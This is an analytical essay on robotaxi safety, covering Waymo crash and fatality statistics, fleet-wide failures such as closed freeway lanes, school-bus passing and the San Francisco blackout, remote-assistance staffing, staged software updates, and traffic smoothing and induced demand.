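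The insurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study claims by other people against a driver's liability insurance, a measure that takes some account of blame. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It had 86 and 90 per cent fewer than people driving newer cars, which have better safety features.

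A more independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. Only 22 per cent qualified, even including the doubtful cases. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

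Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on just two Waymo crashes.

The 81 per cent from IIHS and Waymo's own 82 per cent match so closely partly by luck. IIHS put the human injury rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate for human drivers there, probably because IIHS covered the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Its injury rate for Waymo's cars was also lower than Waymo's own. A deliberately harsh test is to compare Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that few people would report, with the overall human rate of 1.49 from IIHS. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower.

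Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so only their analysis was independent. They also note that about half of the Waymos in their sample were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when somebody was aboard. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

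None of these studies gives a crash rate for careful drivers. Waymo uses a computer model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. But it can't turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

Reviews of individual crashes provide a little evidence about how safely the cars drive. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the reviewers thought Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. These findings are consistent with the cars driving at least as well as a careful person in most situations, though the reviewers relied largely on Waymo's own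 descriptions.

### Other companies' records

These results apply only to Waymo. No national rule in the United States requires companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. So although Teoh and colleagues could count the crashes of Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, they could not compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but Tesla redacts its accounts of what happened. Zoox, which operates in Las Vegas, reported five injury crashes from August to mid-March, some with a test driver aboard. Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports. This can show which types of crash a company is prone to, but not how often it crashes. For example, the share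 of a company's crashes that happen at junctions would fall if it had more crashes of every other kind.

China's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. That mileage is not evidence of safety without crash data, which the Chinese government does not publish. Steven Shladover, a professor at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts about self-driving cars crashing or having problems.

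### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can drive a long way without one. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

To show that its fleet's death rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that the American rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to about 294 million miles. Showing that the fleet's rate is at most half the human rate would take twice the distance.

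Waymo's miles have not been free of deaths, however, if we count every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. There have been at least three:

- In January 2025 a fatal crash in San Francisco involved a Waymo with nobody aboard, according to the website Humanoid Liability.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn and yield to a pedestrian, as Waymo's report describes in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the path of another car and died.
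- In August 2026 a driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the road and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The Waymo was empty and had slowed to about 5 mph, as the trade newsletter EVWire reports.

The national death rate is also a poor comparison for these crashes, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues collected records that allow a closer comparison. In the four urban areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

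The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which gives a rate of about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With two events instead of none, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million. This bound is just above the human rate, so Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but the evidence falls slightly short of the usual statistical standard. The comparison is rough because the human figure isn't weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives, and one more death within those miles would raise the bound to 2.9.

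Changes to the software make the problem worse. A fleet driving about 4 million miles a week needs 17 months to drive 294 million miles, and engineers will have altered the software many times by then. Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its software. Simulation can fill part of the gap. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. But a simulation can test the software only on dangers somebody has thought to include, and past human crashes don't include the new mistakes a self-driving car might make.

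### Does delay cost lives?

If self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect allows crashes that they would have prevented. Kalra and Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, compared introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo, which cites the work in defence of its own expansion, they found that introducing the cars earlier could prevent more harm.

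Suppose, for example, that human drivers in some region cause 1,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10 per cent safer could replace them all now, and cars that are 90 per cent safer will be ready in ten years. Starting now rather than waiting prevents 100 deaths a year, or 1,000 over the decade. The benefit is greater if experience on real roads helps engineers finish the better cars sooner.

But an early start can also set the technology back. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down programmes. If a similar reaction delayed the 90 per cent cars by two years, the delay would result in 1,800 deaths that those cars would have prevented, more than the 1,000 deaths prevented by the early start.

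Waymo estimates that its cars now prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This assumes that every mile they drive replaces a mile driven by a human. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds a little risk. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) objects that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall as the service grew. They rose 0.4 per cent, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025 (the article gives the rise as 2.6 per cent). City totals are a weak test, though, because humans still drive most of the traffic and many other things affect the totals.

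The argument from delay is strongest for expanding a fleet that already has a good safety record. A new company can't rely on it, because nobody knows yet whether its cars are safer than human drivers, and if they are more dangerous, keeping them off the road saves lives.

### Consent and unequal risks

Passengers choose to ride in a self-driving car, but nearby cyclists have not agreed to take part in a road test. Medical researchers normally need each participant's consent, even when they expect a treatment to help. Learner drivers, however, already use public roads without the consent of the cyclists around them. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

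That is a fair reply about the amount of risk, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about consent. Learners have to practise on real roads to gain a skill that many adults need, whereas a company tests for profit and can do much of the work on tracks and in simulation first. Since nobody can ask every pedestrian, public authorities have to consent on their behalf. This consent is weaker, and it means little unless residents are told about the tests, can see the results and have some way to get the tests stopped.

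The people who benefit may also be different from the people who face new risks. If a fleet prevents ten deaths but causes two that human drivers would not have caused, the ten lives saved do not help the families of the two who died. The trade is easier to defend when every group of road users faces less risk, a condition like the one Germany's ethics commission set for programming that reduces casualties. Waymo's own figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists meet this condition. The IIHS sample contains only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, too few to confirm the result for them. Those crashes put Waymo's rate 19 per cent above the human rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 per cent below the human rate to almost four times as high.

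A low average crash rate can also hide a recurring fault. If a single flaw had caused ten more injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in such crashes would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent. The crash rate also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as when Waymos repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which the NTSB (2026), the federal accident investigator, is examining. A low crash rate doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place when the company could fix it or keep its cars away from the situations that trigger it.

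### Road tests and staged permits

Regulators can't demand proof about deaths before they allow driverless cars, because only extensive driving on public roads could provide it. But they can match the size of a permit to the evidence so far. Less severe crashes are more common, so the 3/*n* rule gives much shorter distances for them. The last column is based on a fleet of 50 cars, each driving 200 miles a day.

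| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.49 per million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | 2 million | about 200 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles (Waymo) | 14 million | about 4 years |
| Fatal crash | 2.2 per 100 million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | 136 million | about 37 years |

A company could begin on closed tracks, where the regulator would check that the cars meet a minimum standard for detecting children, adults and wheelchair users. It would then test on a few public streets with safety drivers, who offer bystanders only partial protection. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a safety driver, and in January 2026 a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep in Atlanta before the car hit a fire hydrant. A good record at this stage also reflects the safety drivers' skill, so it can't prove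 that the cars are safe without them.

The first driverless permit could therefore cover about 50 cars. If they drove 2 million miles without an injury crash, the company could expand. One injury crash would raise the required distance to about 3.2 million miles, and further crashes would raise it more. Freeways, snow or a major software change would need new evidence, because the earlier driving wouldn't have covered them.

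The three standards can work together in such a scheme. The cars would have to be safer than the average driver before each expansion. After any serious crash, investigators would ask whether a careful driver would have avoided it, including by approaching more slowly. The cars would have to stop driving in any conditions that trigger a known serious fault, whatever their crash rate. For this to work, the permit must require companies to report their mileage by month, place and whether a human was driving or supervising, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

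## What changes when one piece of software drives a whole fleet?

Even in a fleet with a low average crash rate, many cars can fail at the same time, which a city's human drivers do not do. All the cars run much the same software, so a flaw in one car is usually present in the others. When one flaw or event makes many cars fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

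Suppose a city has 3,000 robotaxis, and each stalls independently on one day in 10,000 (the numbers are invented). The city averages 0.3 stalls a day, or about two a week, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in 800 billion. Suppose instead that a shared flaw stops all 3,000 cars on one day in 10,000. The average is still 0.3 stalls a day, but the failures come about 27 years apart on average, and each one leaves 3,000 cars blocking the streets at once.

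The second city suffers far more harm, because tow crews can deal with only a few cars at a time. If 20 crews each need half an hour per car, clearing 3,000 stalled cars takes them 75 hours. The average car then blocks the road for nearly 38 hours, compared with half an hour for a car that stalls alone. An ambulance can usually get round one stalled car, but hundreds may block every route. Both cities have the same average number of stalls, so a regulator who looked only at that average would miss the difference in harm.

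Cars that run the same software can all repeat the same wrong decision. If the software misreads a road sign, every car that meets the sign can make the same mistake until engineers change the software, whereas one human driver's misreading doesn't cause other drivers to misread it. But a software update can also reach every car within days, while correcting one human driver doesn't correct the others.

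Waymo made one such correction in November 2026. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the formal recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). (A recall of a self-driving car is often a notice to the regulator and a software update, with no visit to a garage.) It is too early to know whether the correction will prevent the problem from recurring, as some of Waymo's others have failed to do.

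### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed, mostly for construction. The Washington Times (2026) gives the spring incidents, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the autumn ones:

| Date | Area | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
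| 1 October to 6 November | – | 8 |
| 9 November | – | 3 |

At least 15 of the 24 incidents happened on three days. Independent mistakes would be more spread out, so the clusters suggest that cars with the same flaw were meeting the same conditions. According to NHTSA, the software in the spring incidents failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles a badly chosen weight in a planner, and it was copied into 3,871 cars.

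Waymo took its cars off all freeways on 19 May, the day after the San Francisco incidents, and was still developing a fix when it issued a recall in June (O'Kane, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones*). It resumed freeway rides later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

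The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more drove into lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, citing the recall notice).

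California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department imposed the ban because these incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

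Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Restricting the cars took one day in May, but six months later the company still had no lasting fix. The DMV is right to ask for a demonstration, since the cars had started entering closed lanes again after the company's earlier corrections.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Georgia and Texas sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one violation, the car moved off while a student was crossing.

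NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, and Waymo finished a software update a month later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools. But the Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

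One later case began with a human error rather than a software error. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But police can deal with those drivers one by one, whereas fining Waymo prevents further violations only if the company changes its software or how its remote staff work.

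Talk1370 (2026) reports another violation on 25 March. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update Waymo had described as complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation.

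In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. By then Waymo may have several times as many cars on the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, their requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

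The city's transport agency put together the consequences for the state regulator in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes each. In 96 per cent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Several stoppages affected emergency and public transport:

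- A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic at the burning substation.
- Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a separate fire.
- Stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of them for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40 per cent more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., but reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., because cancelling new rides didn't move the cars already stuck.

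The agency admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records. But Waymo had received a warning about the hotline. In June 2025 dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure in the cars. Each car stopped and requested help as its designers intended, but nobody had prepared for hundreds doing so at once. Within days, Waymo began sending its cars an update with information about regional power cuts. By March it had also changed its staffing for major incidents, its representatives told a city hearing (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

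The day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin. On 4 July, several Waymos had to be towed in San Francisco after their batteries died in holiday traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). Dead batteries are a different fault, so we can't tell from the July breakdown whether the update for dark signals works. But fixing one shared weakness can still leave a fleet with others.

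In a comparable failure in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, so many of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped at once that a shared cause is likely. Correcting the problem has been slow, since full service had not returned more than seven months later. It will not be clear whether the correction lasts until the service is back.

### When should a confused car stop?

Stopping is usually the safe choice for a single car that is unsure what to do on a quiet street, but it can shift the danger to people whose risk the planning software leaves out. Software that plans a few seconds ahead estimates the risk of a nearby collision, but not the risk to a patient in an ambulance half a mile away.

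Suppose a car crossing a dark junction without confirmation has a one in a million chance of seriously injuring someone. Over 7,000 crossings, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.007. Suppose also that confirmation would have prevented all of these, but that the queue for it had more than a 0.7 per cent chance of causing one equally serious harm, for example by delaying an ambulance. Then the cars should have crossed without waiting for confirmation. The real risk is unknown and may be higher in a blackout, when pedestrians are also crossing without signals. That is a reason to cross slowly, but it doesn't justify waiting in the junction.

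If the software can't determine what to do at a school bus, the car should stay where it is, because waiting usually delays other drivers by only a minute or so, while driving on could kill a child. At a closed lane, the car should keep out and take another route if it can.

Engineers therefore can't set one level of caution for every kind of confusion. The right level also depends on how many other cars have stopped, which the company can track but a single car can't detect. Waymo says its confirmation rule was a precaution from its early deployment and that it is now adjusting the rule to its current scale. When a car has to stop, it should first clear the junction and leave room for emergency vehicles.

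### How many remote staff are enough?

At the March hearing, Waymo said it had 70 remote assistance workers for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars even if all 70 worked at the same time. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when requests are spread out. If 800 cars ask for help at once and each answer takes a minute, 70 workers need more than 11 minutes to reach the last car. Answering everyone within two minutes would take 400 workers. If only one in ten of those cars needed to ask, 70 workers could answer them all within two minutes.

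Making cars less dependent on human confirmation can therefore do more than hiring, but only if the cars are right when they act without it. More staff would not necessarily have prevented the January school-bus error. A company could require two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each worker is wrong one time in 100 and their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in 10,000. But they may be looking at the same unclear image, so the benefit would be smaller.

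Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Companies should keep the two services separate so that requests from cars can't tie up the line that firefighters use to report those cars. California law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds since July 2026.

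Waymo's managers said they could add staff as demand rose but did not tell the hearing how many. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Exercises are a better test than a fixed ratio of staff to cars, because the number of workers required depends on how often the cars need help. A regulator could simulate a power cut across half a city and measure how long the company takes to clear the streets.

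### Releasing updates in stages

An update can introduce the same fault into every car that receives it. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles, and the company runs 4,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day. If every car gets the update at once, the fleet makes about eight such mistakes a day. If only 40 cars get it, they make one about every 12 days, and engineers have time to notice the mistake and withdraw the update.

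The drawback is that the other 3,960 cars keep the old software. Engineers would need about 300,000 miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the new mistake at least once, which takes 40 cars more than five weeks. If the old version has its own fault that appears once every 200,000 miles, the rest of the fleet makes about 150 mistakes in that time. Starting with 400 cars would cut the test to about four days and the old mistakes to about 14, but would cause ten times as many new mistakes each day until somebody noticed the problem.

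A company can often avoid this dilemma by first keeping every car away from the conditions that trigger the old fault, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways in May. The company can then test the repair on a few cars with safety drivers and lift the restriction in stages. For the same reason, Waymo should have accepted the request to suspend service around schools. It would have lost some rides by avoiding those streets at the start and end of the school day, but children would not have had to depend on an unproven update.

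### Cars from rival companies

Careful testing within one company doesn't reveal how its cars will behave around a rival's. The merging deadlock that Borenstein and colleagues describe is one example. They note that the American government's safety checklist at the time dealt mainly with single cars.

If both cars wait for the other, they stay stuck, and if both are programmed to go after two seconds, they get in each other's way again. Random choice can break the tie. If each car moves with a probability of one half in each round, exactly one moves half the time, so the deadlock lasts two rounds on average. (Both may also start together, so they would have to begin slowly enough to stop.)

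A company could gain time for its passengers by making its cars never give way. Rivals' more cautious cars would let them through, giving those rivals a reason to make their own cars more aggressive. A common rule for who gives way would remove this advantage if it relied on things everyone can see, such as which vehicle arrived first or is already in the lane. Human drivers could follow it too, and it would still work if a radio link failed. Permits could also require rival companies to test their cars together on a closed track before sharing a city's streets.

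Coordinating the cars through one central controller would create a new shared weakness. Borenstein and colleagues warn about tight coupling, in which parts of a system depend on each other so closely that a fault can spread before anyone can step in. Separate fleets limit the damage. If three companies with independent software each ran 1,000 of the 3,000 cars in the first example, a flaw in one company's software would leave the other 2,000 cars moving. Such failures would happen three times as often, but the tow crews could clear each in about a day. Much of this benefit disappears if all three fleets rely on the same mobile network or map supplier.

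### Cyberattack as a shared cause

An attacker who gained control of a company's update or dispatch system could affect many cars at once. The attacker could also time the failure to do the most harm, for example during an earthquake or a large fire, so an average failure rate is even less useful here than it is for accidental flaws.

Some of the protections against accidents also help against attacks. Sending updates in stages gives staff time to notice a malicious one, and separate controls for each city can stop an attack from reaching the whole fleet. Each car should check that an update comes from the company, and should keep basic safeguards, such as braking for people, that no remote command can switch off.

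The power to stop every car remotely is harder to judge. City officials might want it in an emergency, but it would also be an obvious target for attackers. A safer version would need approval from more than one person, cover only a limited area and tell cars to pull over where they won't block the road. A car that lost contact with the company should be able to pull over this way by itself.

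## Do self-driving fleets relieve traffic or add to it?

Self-driving cars can smooth the traffic behind them by driving steadily. They can also add to traffic by making travel easier or cheaper, which can increase the number of miles people and empty vehicles cover. Field trials support the smoothing effect, but only over a few hundred metres of road. The added travel probably has a larger effect, so without charges or limits, self-driving cars are likely to make city traffic worse.

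### How a jam forms with nothing in the way

When a driver on a crowded road brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment later and brakes a little harder. Each driver after that brakes harder still, until somebody stops. Cars then pull away from the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave, and it can form without a crash, junction or lane closure.

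One car can absorb a stop-and-go wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front repeatedly drives at 10 metres a second for 20 seconds and then stands still for 20 seconds. A car that follows at the average speed, a steady 5 metres a second, falls 100 metres further behind while the leader moves and makes up that distance while the leader stands. It loses no time, and the cars behind it don't have to stop either. But it needs 100 metres of spare road, and other drivers may pull into the gap.

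Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the idea on a circular track 260 metres round. They told 21 or 22 drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Waves appeared within three minutes in every run. One car then switched to steady driving, with these results:

| Run | Who controlled the steady car's speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars passing per hour |
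|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software, at a speed set by an observer | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B | A trained human driver | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C | Software that estimated the average speed itself | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The percentages cover all the cars on the track, but they compare the first period with a wave to the best period with steady driving, which makes the method look better. In run A, raising the target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres a second brought the wave back. Run C saved fuel without letting more cars through, so smoothing traffic doesn't always speed it up. In run B, a person with a speedometer achieved much of the benefit, which shows that it comes from the style of driving.

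The track also exaggerated the problem. Drivers could not change lanes or leave, and the waves were about ten times as dense as on a real freeway, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026).

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 many of the same researchers tested the method on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project aimed to save at least 10 per cent of the energy used in traffic. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, published in 2025, describes the test as the largest experiment so far in controlling traffic from moving vehicles.

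*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system worked. People steered the 100 cars, which were not self-driving, while added electronics adjusted their adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. A central server combined the cars' own reports with commercial traffic data about three minutes old and sent each car a target speed. In 97 of the cars, a small neural network then chose the cruise-control settings. Its reward function penalised sharp acceleration, straying from the target speed, gaps that were too small or too large, and the average fuel use of a group of simulated vehicles. This last term rewarded the network for saving other people's fuel, an externality that a planner built only for its own passengers would ignore.

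Cameras along four miles of road tracked every vehicle. The test cars made up an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, and their controllers were on for 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent the next day. Lee and colleagues describe a traffic wave that shrank as two active cars drove through it, grew as four inactive cars drove through, and shrank again behind several active cars. They don't report an overall fuel saving for the road. They also point to a patch of high fuel use where all the controllers were off, but bad traffic may have turned the controllers off, because hard braking and close cut-ins can switch off cruise control.

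*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement, though it covers only one test car in one traffic wave. The variance in speed was 52 per cent lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. In a lane without a test car, the same wave continued. But the oscillations returned about 600 metres behind the test car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5 per cent higher than in front.

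If vehicles in slow traffic are 20 metres apart, 600 metres of one lane holds 30 of them. So roughly one vehicle in 30 would have to drive this way, spread evenly over every lane, for the smoothed stretches to join up. That share is small, but it is at the top of the range in the trial. Benjamin Seibold, one of the researchers, expected large fuel savings but said the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion", in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022).

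### How much fuel could smoother traffic save?

Ji and colleagues estimated the most that smoothing could achieve on the same road. They reconstructed more than 500,000 journeys from nine weeks of morning rush hours in 2024. For each journey, a program calculated a smoother version that began and ended at the same time and place, never overtook the original and never fell more than a tenth of a mile behind it. They then ran both versions through the US government's standard emissions model.

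The smoother journeys cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by 9.8 to 14.1 per cent, depending on the lane. Emissions from the two heavier types of truck fell by about 26 and 32 per cent, because heavy vehicles use so much energy to get moving again. With a gap of only 32 metres, car emissions still fell by 6 to 11 per cent, so most of the benefit is possible without the huge gaps that encourage other drivers to cut in.

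These savings are modelled and assume that the smoothing works perfectly. They don't measure time saved, because the method holds each journey's duration fixed. Savings were smallest in the worst traffic, at 2.5 per cent on a day when a crash or similar incident closed several lanes. The modelled vehicles all burned petrol or diesel, and electric cars would probably gain less because they recover some energy when they brake.

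Robotaxis can't provide much of this benefit now, because the waves in these studies form on freeways and Waymo has paused its freeway rides. A company also has little commercial reason to smooth traffic, since its car would have to leave the gap ahead of it while the drivers behind saved the fuel. Trucks look like a better place to start, because their operators would keep much of the fuel savings.

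Ji and colleagues give an average saving of 11.6 per cent for a typical stretch of their data. Driving 13 per cent more miles would cancel that saving, so whether self-driving cars reduce emissions depends heavily on how much extra driving they cause.

### Why easier travel means more trips

When travel becomes quicker, cheaper or more pleasant, people make trips that weren't worth the trouble before. Transport planners call this induced demand. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, puts it into a simple model. Someone takes a trip if

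*u* ≥ *t* × *α* + *f*

Here *u* is what the trip is worth to them, *t* is how long it takes, *α* is the burden of an hour of travelling in lost time and effort, and *f* is the fare.

Suppose a person values a 30-minute trip at 12 dollars and the fare is 5 dollars. If an hour of travel costs them 20 dollars, the trip costs 15 dollars including the fare, and they stay at home. If they can work or sleep on the way, an hour might cost them only 10 dollars. The trip then costs 10 dollars including the fare, and they go. This adds a car to the traffic, even though the road, distance and fare are the same.

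Congestion eventually limits the extra trips. In this example, the person keeps travelling until traffic stretches the journey beyond 42 minutes, when the total cost passes 12 dollars. People who find travelling less unpleasant will therefore also put up with longer jams, including ones that delay buses and people who still have to drive themselves.

The extra trips also have benefits. Gilbert expects some of them to come from young and older people who cannot drive now, and a visit to a friend or a doctor may matter a great deal to them. In the example, the passenger gains a benefit worth 2 dollars. The trip is worth making if it delays other people by a total of 1 dollar's worth of time, but if the delay is worth 3 dollars, everyone together is 1 dollar worse off. The passenger has no reason to consider the delay, because other people bear it.

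Gilbert estimates emissions by multiplying the total length of all trips by a fixed rate per mile. He accepts that this is crude but argues that a rough measure is better than ignoring the effect. That seems right, but the formula leaves out the miles a car drives to reach a passenger, which may equal the miles it drives with one. It also treats where people live as fixed. Over a longer period, people who mind commuting less may move further out, which Gilbert models separately.

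The value of time should matter most for privately owned cars. Someone who switches from a taxi to a robotaxi could already read or sleep on the way, so the fare and the waiting time matter more to them.

### Households with a chauffeur

Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere, so Mustapha Harb and colleagues simulated owning one by giving people a free chauffeur for their own car. The chauffeur could drive them around, or run errands and collect the children without them. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018) reports a pilot in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 13 people had a chauffeur for a week. Their cars covered 83 per cent more miles than usual.

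A later experiment with 43 households around Sacramento found a 60 per cent increase in miles driven. More than half of the extra miles were driven with nobody from the household aboard, on errands or on the way to fetch someone. The households also used public transport much less.

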